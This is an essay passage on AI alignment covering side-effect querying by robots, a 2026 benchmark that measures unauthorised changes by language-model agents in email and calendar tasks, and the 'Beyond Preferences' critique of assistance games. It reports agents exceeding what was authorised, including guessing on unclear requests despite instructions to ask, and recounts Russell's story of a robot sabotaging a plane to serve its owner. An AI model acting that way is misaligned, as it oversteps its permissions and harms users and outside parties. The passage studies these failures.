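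The other approach is for the robot to ask the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of the robot's world into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The robot treats the unknown features as forbidden until the user says otherwise. In effect, it follows "all else being equal" as a rule, with exceptions for the features it has permission to change.

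In their example, a robot has to reach a switch and turn it off as fast as it safely can. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Three slower routes go through a closed door, and two of these also involve moving a box that may hold something fragile. The robot first works out which permissions could affect its choice: those for the carpet, that door and two of the boxes. It never asks about another door and a third box, because the best route doesn't disturb them whatever the user says.

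Suppose the robot can ask about only one feature, and that crossing the carpet would save 10 minutes over a long route that disturbs nothing, while opening the door would save 4. If it asks about the carpet, it misses a saving of at most 4 minutes, which happens if the user objects to the dirt but wouldn't have minded the door. If it asks about the door, it could miss a saving of 10, so it asks about the carpet. This choice follows the *minimax-regret* rule, which minimizes the largest possible missed saving and doesn't require a guess about how likely the user is to say yes.

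Zhang and colleagues found that their method of choosing a question was faster than a more exhaustive search and chose better questions than the best known rule of thumb. Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), deals with cases where the robot knows of no safe route at the start. The robot then tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe route or proves that none exists.

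A robot can ask only about things it knows it might change. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot that pushes a box across a rug without knowing that this dirties the rug. The paper proposes learning from the user's feedback, or changing the surroundings so that less can go wrong.

### Tests on language-model agents

The same problem has appeared in office software. A language-model agent carries out a written request by using tools such as an email program, and most tests check only whether it completed the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also checks what else the agent changed. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares this list with the changes the agent made.

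Eleven models attempted every task once, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. Half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects outside the organisation, such as an email to a customer. The rate depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | Example of an unauthorised change | Share of runs |
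|---|---|---|
| unclear request | asked to forward Alice's email, the agent picks one of two with the same subject | 38.8% |
| temptation to do more | asked to answer a customer, it also comments on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| similar targets | asked to answer the latest request, it answers an older or look-alike one | 7.8% |
| knock-on effects | asked to move a meeting, it sends new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

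Among runs that reached the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. This figure overstates the risk in successful runs, because the benchmark sets no goal for unclear requests and counts every attempt at them as a success. On the 156 clear tasks the figure was 4.1 per cent, and a test of the goal alone would have missed all of those changes. That rate is still too high for an assistant with access to a company's email.

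A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1 per cent, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro made them least often, in 5.5 per cent of runs, and tied for the fewest goals reached.

The benchmark measures whether an action was permitted rather than whether it did harm, and some users would be glad of the extra comment on the ticket. The paper presents its lists as a default that others can inspect and does not claim that they are the only correct boundary. The models' behaviour on unclear requests is harder to excuse, because they had been explicitly instructed to ask instead of guessing. When the two possible targets belonged to the same email thread or a similar linked structure, models acted without asking 76.1 per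 cent of the time.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a similar failure in training. When a request could refer to more than one contact, none of its trained models learned to ask which one the user meant. It cites earlier research that traces such guessing to training on next-word prediction, which teaches language models to fill in missing details. It also cites research that trained agents on examples of clarifying conversations and found that a model needs such examples to recognise a vague request.

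Designers can also put limits outside the model. The same paper describes systems that give each tool call only the access it needs, or that block hard-to-reverse actions. These limits resemble Zhang and colleagues' forbidden features, with the software enforcing the rule. They can stop an agent from deleting a calendar, but not from forwarding the wrong one of Alice's two emails if it has permission to forward either.

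### Are preferences the right target?

All these methods assume that Harriet has preferences for the machine to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges both that assumption and the idea that a machine should aim to satisfy those preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first object to assuming a complete utility function, because they think people don't always have a complete ranking of their options. Wellman and Doyle had treated goals as partial information about such a ranking. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in the second country would make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues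 cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

When Robbie has no ranking for a pair of outcomes, Harriet may not have one either. He has been assuming that he could learn her ranking by asking, but if she has none, asking won't help, and a robot that insists on an answer may get one she makes up on the spot. The basic assistance game can't represent this, because it gives her a payoff for every outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend studying representations that can leave some pairs unranked, including CP-nets. They concede that compact utility functions are useful in practice, because a long list of separate comparisons would take up too much space and give little guidance in new situations.

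A second criticism is that a preference records only that one thing is better than another, not why. People build their preferences from reasons and values such as health, honesty or beauty, and a machine that doesn't know the reasons will struggle to predict what they would want in a new case. Russell's example of the tired traveller supports this, since a robot has to know she wants perking up before it can suggest tea instead.

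Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' third criticism is that preferences can't serve as the target for a general assistant, because they change over time and from one setting to another. They would instead have the assistant meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should agree on. Other systems would follow standards suited to their own roles.

Russell's book, published five years earlier, contains material for a reply. He thinks people can decide for themselves what they ought to want, so philosophers and AI researchers don't need to decide it for them. He takes this from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that the final test of what is good for someone is that person's own wants. Somebody has to write the standards for a role, and Harriet may not share them. Russell also denies that his approach imposes one set of values, since the machine only predicts what each person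 prefers, as a chef learns to cook for different customers. In his later essay, he adds that researchers have extended assistance games to people who are imperfectly rational or don't know their own preferences, but he lists changing preferences as an open problem.

This reply works better against the charge of imposing values than against the argument from gaps. A robot being unsure of Harriet's payoffs is different from Harriet having no payoffs for some comparisons. The two sides also disagree about the aim itself, as one of Russell's stories shows. Harriet has a meeting with the secretary-general at half past seven and has forgotten her anniversary dinner at seven, so Robbie arranges a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell agrees that a robot loyal only to Harriet is unacceptable, and he would have it count the preferences of everyone affected. Such a robot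 would leave the plane alone if the delay harmed the passengers more than it helped Harriet, but might delay it if the plane were nearly empty. An assistant that followed the standards of its role would presumably refuse in both cases.
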